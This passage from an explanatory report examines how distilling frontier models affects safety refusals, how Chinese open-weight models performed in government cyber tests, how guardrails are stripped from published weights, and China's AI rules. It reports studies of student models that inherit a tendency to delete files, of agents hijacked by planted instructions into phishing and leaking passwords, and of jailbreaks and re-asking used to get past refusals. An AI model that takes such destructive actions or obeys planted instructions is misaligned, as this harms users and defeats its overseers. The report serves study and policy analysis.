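| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on the safer model's responses made all the student models easier to misuse, although the change for Llama was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to the kind of response the students were trained on. Another model classed 57 percent of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33 percent as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student can easily learn to discuss the subject without learning which help the teacher withholds.

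When the researchers removed the boundary cases, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start. Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer, so boundary cases can't be the whole explanation. Forgetting probably contributed too, since all three students got worse at school mathematics.

The strength of the student's original guardrails also matters. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing collections of safe responses written by larger models. SafeChain contains reasoning and answers from DeepSeek's R1. STAR-1 contains about 1,000 examples, which an AI judge selected from the responses of a larger teacher reasoning from a written safety policy. The table gives the share of harmful responses on StrongReject, another standard test.

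| Student | Before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% |

Training on SafeChain made the poorly guarded students somewhat safer and the well-guarded ones far more dangerous, and all four ended up giving harmful responses to roughly 40 to 55 percent of the prompts. Testing only the Qwen models would have made distilling safe responses look harmful, while testing only the DeepSeek models would have made it look helpful. This explains much of the conflict between published results. Zhang's students started out giving unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 percent of prompts, so they had more room to get worse than to improve.

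Lee and colleagues also had two small models from different families, Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, write safety examples for each other. This is closer to the alleged copying, in which teacher and student come from different companies. The DeepSeek model improved by 14.3 points on a combined measure of harmful answers and needless refusals. But the Qwen model, trained on the DeepSeek model's examples, lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests.

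A theoretical paper, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offers a simple way to see why both teacher and student matter. Let *R* be the share of ordinary requests a model answers and *S* the share of hazardous requests it refuses. In their model,

logit(*R*) + logit(*S*) = *K*, where logit(*u*) = ln(*u* / (1 − *u*)).

*K* measures how well the model distinguishes ordinary requests from hazardous ones. For a given *K*, the developer can make a model more helpful only by making it less safe. Fitting *K* to data from an earlier experiment gave a value of about 3.5. At that value, a model that answers 95 percent of ordinary requests refuses 63 percent of hazardous ones, and a model that answers 99 percent of ordinary requests refuses about 25 percent of hazardous ones.

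Distillation changes *K* as follows:

*K*(after) = *K*(before) + *B*(ordinary) − *B*(hazardous).

Here *B* measures how strongly the teacher's behaviour pushes the student towards answering each kind of request. A well-guarded teacher pushes the student towards answering ordinary requests and away from answering hazardous ones, so *K* rises.

Du and colleagues' equations can also describe a copier whose data contains only answers, a case they do not consider. If the student applies the push towards answering to every request, the two *B* terms cancel and *K* does not change. The student can still tell the two kinds of request apart as well as before, but it answers more of both. With *B* equal to 1, a student that refused 90 percent of hazardous requests would then refuse 77 percent. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the paper contains no new experiments and sorts all requests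 into two kinds.

The safety-training results also bear on the claim that copiers never add guardrails, because they suggest that adding some takes few resources. Training on about 1,000 examples cut one DeepSeek student's harmful responses from 54 to 3.5 percent, although the student also began refusing 12 percent of harmless test questions. THINKSAFE needs no teacher. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and the student should refuse, keeps the responses that a safety classifier accepts, and trains the student on them without the instruction. This cut Qwen3 8B's harmful responses on HarmBench from 35 to 9 percent, with no loss of average reasoning performance. The method assumes that the student has already had some safety training.

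Over-refusal is also avoidable. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher model until it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and the students trained on it learned its safety behaviour without its over-refusal. A copier that wants basic refusals can therefore have them, even if they are missing from its distilled data.

### Habits that pass through clean data

All this assumes that a student learns only what its training text visibly contains, which some experiments contradict. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from text that seems unrelated to the trait.

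In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. They had it write plans for harmless tasks, removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained a student model on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, the student model chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent before training.

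Part of that increase was unrelated to deletion and came from the teacher's short plans, which taught the student to act at once. A control student, whose teacher was trained in the same style but to prefer reversible actions, also chose destruction 6.9 percent of the time. In a more realistic test, where the models could look around before acting and their commands took effect, 33.9 percent of the student's attempts destroyed something, compared with 11.2 percent of the control student's.

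The effect is real but inconsistent, with three training runs of the same experiment giving 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 percent. The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete anything, so they inherited a bad default rather than a general disregard for rules.

Caution might pass in the same hidden way from Claude to a student trained only on its programming answers. Dang and colleagues found that a student of the reversible-action teacher took the reversible action on 82.7 percent of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0 percent before training. But their filter had not removed reversible actions from the data, so this may have been ordinary imitation. Hidden transfer was also weaker between model families. With a Llama teacher, the rate of destructive choices rose by 9 points for a Qwen student and 34 points for a Llama student. A Chinese lab's own model is not built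 on Claude, so a lab that copies Claude probably can't count on receiving its caution this way.

Nobody can tell from the training data what a student model has inherited, so someone has to test the model itself. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models usually test capabilities but not safety.

### From small models to frontier labs

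Most of the student models in these experiments had between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, and the largest, in one of Dang's tests, had 32 billion. DeepSeek's R1 has 685 billion. Researchers use small models because they can afford to train them many times, but the gap is so large that the results may not apply to a frontier lab's models.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to prevent the loss of safety. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on models with 12 to 14 billion weights, unsafe answers still rose, by 0.9 points for a Qwen model, 6.8 for a Gemma and 8.4 for a Llama. SafeChain reduced safety more in Qwen3 8B than in the 0.6-billion version, probably because the larger model had more safety to lose. The student's model family also mattered. In Zhang's tests, Gemma models lost much more safety than Qwen models at both sizes.

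Many of the experiments also used LoRA, a shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA doesn't appear to be the cause either. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, its unsafe answers rose to 19.8 percent, close to the 21.6 percent with LoRA.

The order of training is a more serious difference. Most of these experiments start with a student model that already has guardrails, distil into it and stop. A frontier lab keeps training for months and can do its safety training after the distillation. Distillation might then have no refusals to erase, because the lab wouldn't have added them yet.

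The experiments are good evidence of how distillation changes a model, but they only weakly indicate what a released model will refuse. A large student whose training data contains no refusals probably won't learn to refuse from its teacher, because that mechanism doesn't depend on size. How much of its existing caution it would lose is unknown, and the percentages from small models can't be used to estimate it.

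### Do refusals at the source limit what is copied?

A teacher model's refusals can still benefit the outside world by keeping dangerous skills out of the copier's data, since a distiller cannot train on an answer it never received. For example, Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned instead to models with weaker safeguards.

Refusals offer less protection against the copying of skills that build on general knowledge and reasoning. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless outputs from a guarded model closed about 40 percent of the gap in a dangerous capability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. The paper concluded that safeguards at the source reduce the gain without preventing it. Anthropic,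 where several of the researchers worked, made a similar statement in September about its own research on biological and cyber capabilities. It gave no figures and did not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses and would benefit from restrictions on distillation, which is a reason to want independent replication, particularly with the larger models those labs build.

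If the finding holds up, stricter refusals alone will not solve the problem. A student model could also learn dangerous skills from ordinary help with science and programming, which a developer can't refuse without making its product useless to legitimate customers. The developer could still try to detect who is collecting the answers, but once the student has a dangerous skill, only the copier or whoever hosts the model can provide guardrails on its use.

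## What do the accused labs' models refuse, and how dangerous are they?

A model may fail to carry out a dangerous request because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. Government testers in Britain and the United States have tested for both in models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, three of the labs accused of distilling American models. The models rarely refused requests for cyberattacks, but they performed worse than the strongest American models. Results for other harmful requests were more mixed.

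### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The most detailed public evidence about its hacking skills is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to develop a working attack, called an exploit, for each flaw, and the benchmark records how far it gets. The early stages include crashing the program. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the target runs whatever commands the attacker chooses.

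The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | well above K3 |
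| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | – | 6 or 7 in 10 |

K3 was therefore the best open-weight model at hacking yet, or was about to be, but it was still far behind the leading models. Its one complete attack raised its average, and the other nine attempts reached about step 15. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to. Most real companies would be harder targets, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route its designers had deliberately built in.

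K3's guardrails did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during these tests. The institutes give no refusal rate, so K3 may have refused sometimes. Because K3 was still a hosted service, the finding probably covers any filters on the service as well as the refusals trained into its weights.

For this assessment, the institutes could run only some of their usual cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not test whether K3 would help with biological or chemical weapons.

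The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level guardrails to measure the most each model could do. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities and cannot rank their guardrails. Ordinary customers get the American models with those guardrails on, so in July 2026 an attacker with an ordinary account might have got further with K3 than with a stronger American model whose classifiers blocked the work.

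### DeepSeek and Z.AI

In September 2025, CAISI compared the guardrails of three DeepSeek models with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions that divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Hijacking harms the user, so a company that adopts a poorly guarded model can be harmed even if all its staff are honest.

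Part of the gap on malicious requests may come from how CAISI ran the models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran weights locally rather than using the developers' own services. It could do this with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, but not with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. The test may therefore have compared DeepSeek's trained-in refusals alone with some American models that also had filters. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which was 86 points. The Commerce Department also had a political interest in the result, which its secretary presented as evidence that "American AI dominates".

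CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, in May 2026, covered only capabilities. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks during tests of its hacking skills, usually tasks that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

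Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did somewhat better. CAISI (2026) called its guardrails "mixed" after an assessment completed on 8 July. The model helped with exploit development, as K3 did, and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. But it appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

### The same tasks for several models

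These government tests used different tasks at different times, so it is hard to rank the labs. The Institute of Foundation Models, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, has since tested models from three accused labs on the same set of tasks. It published the results in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its November report on its own open model.

The institute gave each model the same tools, including a browser, files and a command line, in a sealed environment. In 194 tasks, the user openly asked for something malicious. In another 40, the user's request was harmless but a web page, file or tool output contained an attacker's instructions. Another 57 tasks were entirely harmless, to check whether a model was safe only because it refused everything.

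| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests fully refused | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Malicious requests that got no usable help | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Planted instructions that got no usable help | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

K3 refused more than two-thirds of the openly malicious requests here, although its guardrails had not hindered UK AISI and CAISI. The kind of task probably explains the difference, because a request to develop an exploit can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or a security engineer testing a product. In the institute's tests, all four models did badly at refusing to run malicious code. So K3 has guardrails, but they don't cover exploit development. That counts against the strongest version of the view that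 the receiving side adds no guardrails, unless K3 learned all its refusals from a teacher model.

The models were also much more cautious in chat than when acting as agents. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96 percent of a set of harmful chat requests about people and institutions in the Emirates. The institute attributes its own model's failures as an agent to "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the vocabulary of an attack and overlooks what an action would do.

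Small differences in the table mean little. GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests in only four more tasks than K3, out of 194, and each model tried each task only once. Another model graded most of the results. The institute did not include any closed American models in the agent tests, and it did not test whether models would help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It had an incentive to make its own model, K2-Horizon, look good, but it doesn't seem to have done so in the agent tests, where K2-Horizon came last or nearly last on every measure of safety. In the institute's chat tests, though, K2-Horizon refused directly harmful requests more reliably than K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

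Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, which covered models from several accused labs along with American ones, found similar gaps in what models refuse. Across all 27 models, it found that they refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid getting caught) and about planning with AI agents. In 15 percent of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

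### Did distillation cause the weaknesses?

K3 helps with exploits, but none of these tests shows that this is because Moonshot copied Claude's abilities without its refusals. The testers had no version from just before the alleged distillation for comparison.

A different explanation is that K3 may simply lack a filter that Moonshot chose not to build. In the K3 assessment, American models with their system-level guardrails off reached arbitrary code execution on about half the ExploitBench tasks, so any refusals left in their weights apparently did little to stop them. A student model that copied one of them perfectly, refusals included, might therefore still help with exploits. The American companies stop ordinary customers with a classifier on their servers, which distillation cannot copy.

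The accused labs' models don't show a simple link between more copying and fewer refusals. Anthropic's February disclosure attributed far more copying to MiniMax than to DeepSeek. Yet a MiniMax model was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, while a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 almost every time. Two labs can't establish a pattern, particularly when the tests were different and took place ten months apart, but anyone who blames distillation for weak refusals has to explain this difference.

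The American agencies and companies have not accused the institute behind K2-Horizon, but its model also has weak guardrails and refused fewer malicious agent tasks than any of the three Chinese models. The comparison is imperfect because other models wrote much of K2-Horizon's training text. That is also a form of distillation, although nobody has alleged that the institute broke any terms to do it. Still, K2-Horizon shows that a lab can build an agent with weak guardrails without fake accounts or any apparent wish to remove protections.

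The same caution applies to K3's capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so far behind at hacking. This is plausible and fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. But UK AISI and CAISI did not make this claim, and Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking skills.

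Bahrad Sokhansanj, in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), proposes that CAISI investigate directly whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away.

### What changes when the weights are public

The refusal rates above apply to models as their developers released them. Once a lab publishes the weights, any user can remove the refusals, including those the lab added.

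The Financial Times tried this on American models in May 2026 with the AI safety group Alice. According to its story, published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), its journalists used a free tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

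The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total, and that Gemma 4 had lost its safeguards within 90 minutes of its release. These are the creator's own figures, and the download total doesn't measure how many people use the models or how many of them intend harm. One user may download many models, and many users just want a model that doesn't lecture them. But the figures do show that models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find.

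Google replied that removing safeguards is a known challenge for all open models, and that it rigorously evaluates its own before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it considers catastrophically dangerous unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both positions in effect rely on the models' limited capabilities, because neither company can count on refusals once the weights are public.

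Refusals are harder to remove from larger models, but perhaps not by much. Tech Against Terrorism cites earlier research that reduced the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1 percent for less than $200, and a more recent experiment that removed refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. Removing refusals can make a model less capable. The group knew of no major developer that had tried to remove refusals from its own model before releasing it and published the result.

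CAISI attached the same warning to its relatively good results for GLM-5.2. The test measured resistance to cleverly worded prompts, but anyone who hosts the model can bypass its safeguards however well it scored. A lab's refusals still protect against misuse by people who use the official version, probably the majority, but do little against someone determined enough to download a version with the refusals removed.

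Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks and restrict its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. An expert they quoted believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay gave defenders some time, but unverified users can download the weights once they are published, so the restriction lasts only if Z.AI omitted or weakened those capabilities in the published version.

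As AISI points out, a developer also can't improve the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. Some researchers are developing training methods that make refusals harder to remove, but no developer has yet shown that these methods work in a leading model.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and sources. A model stripped of its guardrails adds almost none by explaining how to pick a lock, because a library book explains it too.

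For each weapons-related request, Tech Against Terrorism ran the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded how much the model's answer added. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine of them gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. This is evidence that some models give better information than a web search, but the pilot did not test whether anyone could do more with it.

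Other models belong in the comparison as well as web searches. Suppose that an attacker can use any model and will pick whichever is most willing to help. For a task of difficulty *t*, the protection that refusals provide is then

*P*(*t*) = the lowest *r* among all models with *c* ≥ *t*,

where *c* is a model's capability and *r* is the share of requests for that task it refuses. Models that can't do the task don't count, however willing they are. The marginal risk of a new release, in this simple sense, is the amount by which it lowers *P*.

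Here is an example with invented numbers. An American company hosts a closed model with a capability score of 90 that refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests. A copier hosts a model with a score of 70 that refuses 60 percent. An older open-weight model with a score of 50 is already available with its safeguards removed, and that version refuses 2 percent. The copier then publishes its model's weights, and somebody removes that model's safeguards too.

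| Difficulty of the task | Protection before the release | Protection after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 2% |
| 60 | 60% | 2% |
| 80 | 98% | 98% |

The release adds risk only for tasks with a difficulty between 50 and 70. It makes no difference to the easy task, which the older model could already do, or to the hard one, which the copier's model can't do. If the copier had first raised its refusal rate from 60 to 95 percent, protection on the middle task would have risen to 95 percent, but only until the release. If another lab had already published an equally capable model, improving the copier's guardrails wouldn't have protected that task at all, because attackers would have used the other model.

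The same numbers can be used to separate the effect of distillation from the effect of publishing. If the copier's model would have reached a capability of 65 without distillation, then distillation exposes only the tasks between 65 and 70, and the copier would have exposed those between 50 and 65 anyway by publishing. If the model would have reached only 52, distillation accounts for nearly all the added danger. Nobody outside the accused labs knows which case is closer to the truth.

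The calculation leaves out a great deal:

- **Repeated attempts.** If a model refuses 60 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one answer. UK AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals in much this way.
- **Detection.** A hosted model that answers may also alert its owner to the user, and a downloaded one does not.
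- **Money and hardware.** Tech Against Terrorism puts K3 at 2.8 trillion weights, so few attackers could run it themselves.
- **Everything after the answer.** The attacker still has to follow the instructions correctly, obtain materials and avoid arrest.
- **Defence.** Security teams can use the same open model to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them.

Marginal risk is useful for judging a single release, but it can hide the combined effect of a series, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten labs each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, each can truthfully argue that its own release added little, even though the ten together may have moved a dangerous task from impossible to easy.

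### How much danger does copying add?

Sokhansanj doubts that distillation contributes much. The main evidence is that DeepSeek had some of China's most powerful models, even though Anthropic's February disclosure attributed far less copying to it than to MiniMax or Moonshot. Distillation might mostly help smaller models, or help a leading lab only slightly. Sokhansanj also raises the marginal-risk question of whether existing open-weight models could already give an attacker the same help, and argues for restraint until someone answers it.

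This was a fair reading of the evidence in July, but Anthropic's much higher September count of DeepSeek's exchanges has weakened the contrast between the labs. The rest of the argument still holds, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure what a lab gained from them.

The best evidence that models add little in practice comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Because participants had to do the laboratory work themselves, the trial tests whether models help in practice much more directly than grading their text does. It is a useful check on Tech Against Terrorism's finding that many models give better answers than a web search.

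But the trial tested the models of mid-2025, and open-weight models have since surpassed them. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable in April 2026 as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Only a new trial could show whether stronger models help novices more or whether the difficulty lies in manual skills that better advice doesn't supply. With 153 participants, the original trial could also have missed a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

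The trial is even weaker evidence about hacking, where the model can do the work itself. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. Eight months later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack without human help. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

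Attempts are also getting cheap. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Many of those runs would fail, since V4-Pro got less far on this test than Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model from 2025. But an attacker who loses nothing by failing may not mind.

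These trends do not mean that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones. Closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat it. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task, which suggests that open models had not repeated the jump by July.

People in the field disagree about what this evidence shows. On 17 August, shortly after Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The newsletter DeepLearning.AI, in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, replied that the alarm might exceed the threat and cited K3's zero out of 41. OpenAI sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. But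 K3's score is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, a later model from a different lab, and K3's one complete network attack supports Brockman's warning. Attackers can get into the small, badly defended networks that many companies have without breaking Chrome.

Most of this growth in capability would worry defenders even if none of it came from distillation. To show that copying was responsible, someone would have to find a task that the copied model can do, that no other available unguarded model could do, and that the lab couldn't soon have reached without copying. Nobody has published such a case, and the methods for finding one are unsettled. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating how much AI systems add to what people can already do.

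## Does the copier's own country enforce guardrails?

Every lab that Anthropic and the American agencies have accused of copying is Chinese, so China is the main test of whether a copier's own country enforces guardrails. Chinese regulators do enforce some. They make companies test their chatbots before launch, and the chatbots avoid many political subjects as a result. But these rules exist mainly to keep illegal content away from the Chinese public. No binding rule in force by early December 2026 clearly required a lab to stop its published models from helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Chinese labs mostly decide for themselves what to do about those dangers, and several began doing more in the second half of 2026.

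### What the binding rules cover

China has no general AI law. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists binding statutes and regulations on cybersecurity, data, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Several groups of legal scholars have drafted a general law. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a draft from Nanjing University that would state principles and leave the details to later regulations.

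The most important rule for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Measures forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. If the service could sway public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

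A national standard describes the tests. Under the February 2024 version, the company builds a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set of questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. The first set covers 17 kinds of risk, all concerning politics, public order or discrimination. None is specifically about making a pathogen or a software exploit, although one is a catch-all for anything the law forbids. The standard also urges providers to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either.

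The company does this testing and submits the results, and officials then check the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies with batches of questions, many of them political.

The Measures exempt anyone who develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. This leaves out research models, internal tools and services sold only to foreigners. The duties also apply to services rather than to model weights. Moonshot's chat app in China has to pass the tests, but the Measures contain no separate test for the weights it publishes. If a company in Brazil downloads those weights and runs them for Brazilian customers, the CAC has no service to inspect.

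The Measures mostly leave penalties to other laws. Where those laws set none, the CAC can issue a warning, order changes or suspend the service. It does use such powers. In June 2025 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. The campaign's targets included unregistered services, tools that digitally undress people and tools that clone voices without consent. None of these harms resembles the help with weapons that American officials worry about.

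The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, develop ethical rules and strengthen risk assessment, but it doesn't require developers to do any new testing. The amendments also raised the law's highest fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is small for a leading AI company.

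An older part of the same law addresses cyber misuse more directly. It prohibits supplying programs or tools "specially" used to break into networks or steal data. This could cover selling a chatbot trained for hacking, but probably not supplying a general-purpose model that can also write exploits.

Lawsuits may also put pressure on labs. In autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Someone harmed by a model's output must show both the harm and the provider's fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system is more autonomous. A lab that publishes an agent with no protection against hacking might therefore face more liability than one that publishes a simple chatbot,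 but only if a victim sues and can trace the attack to that model.

### How quickly companies obey

When a rule does apply, Chinese companies may withdraw features to comply, as they did with China's companion-AI regulation. The regulation covers services that imitate a human personality and hold sustained emotional conversations with users. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. By early July, ByteDance and Alibaba had both announced that they would switch off customised agents in Doubao and Qwen by that date, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested when they lost their chat histories.

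Three of the country's largest technology companies removed popular features before anyone had fined them. They acted quickly partly because the features ran on their own servers and were easy to remove, unlike published weights.

### What censorship proves

Political censorship is the best evidence that the state can make labs train restrictions into a model. CAISI tested for it in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to the share for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7 percent in English, and the model was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic.

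Some of that gap may be accidental. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text would repeat official views to some extent even if nobody trained it to. But Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive answers about dissidents and party leaders. If that is correct, DeepSeek was working on the problem deliberately. Webster (2026) also writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release.

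Censorship shows that Chinese labs know how to train refusals into a model and that Beijing can make them do it, so neither can use inability as an excuse. It is weaker evidence that the same methods would contain a dangerous skill.

Political restrictions are easier to check than safety guardrails. An official can write a list of forbidden subjects and judge each answer by reading it. Judging whether an answer about a virus gives dangerous help requires a biologist, and testing hacking skill requires a realistic target to attack.

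Political restrictions also reduce a model's commercial value less than safety restrictions do. A model can refuse to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square and still be just as good at programming, whereas refusing to examine software for flaws makes it worse at a job that many paying customers want done.

Censorship only has to work inside China. Kimi K2 Thinking's low score in English suggests that neither Moonshot nor the CAC cares much what foreign users read. Foreign users can also remove the restrictions, as the American company Perplexity did in February 2025 when it published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 with the censorship trained out. But a model's refusal to help with malware has to hold for users everywhere, because an attack on a Chinese hospital can start in any country.

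The difference also comes from the rules' original purpose. China's AI regulations grew out of its control of online publishing, so they concentrate on what large numbers of people might read or be persuaded to do. Someone who privately asks how to make a toxin doesn't influence public opinion. For that threat, the state can rely on the police and on the identity checks and surveillance that Webster describes as part of going online in China, but these measures do nothing about users abroad.

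### A draft rule on hacking tools

China's closest thing to a binding rule on dangerous capabilities is a draft that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The Ministry of Commerce says attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure. The comment period ended on 15 November.

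The controls would have large exceptions. According to the ministry's explanation, they would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, and remote use through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as an export. A Chinese company would need permission to send a flaw-finding model privately to a foreign customer, but a foreigner could use the same model over the internet without permission. If the company had already published the weights, the customer could download them.

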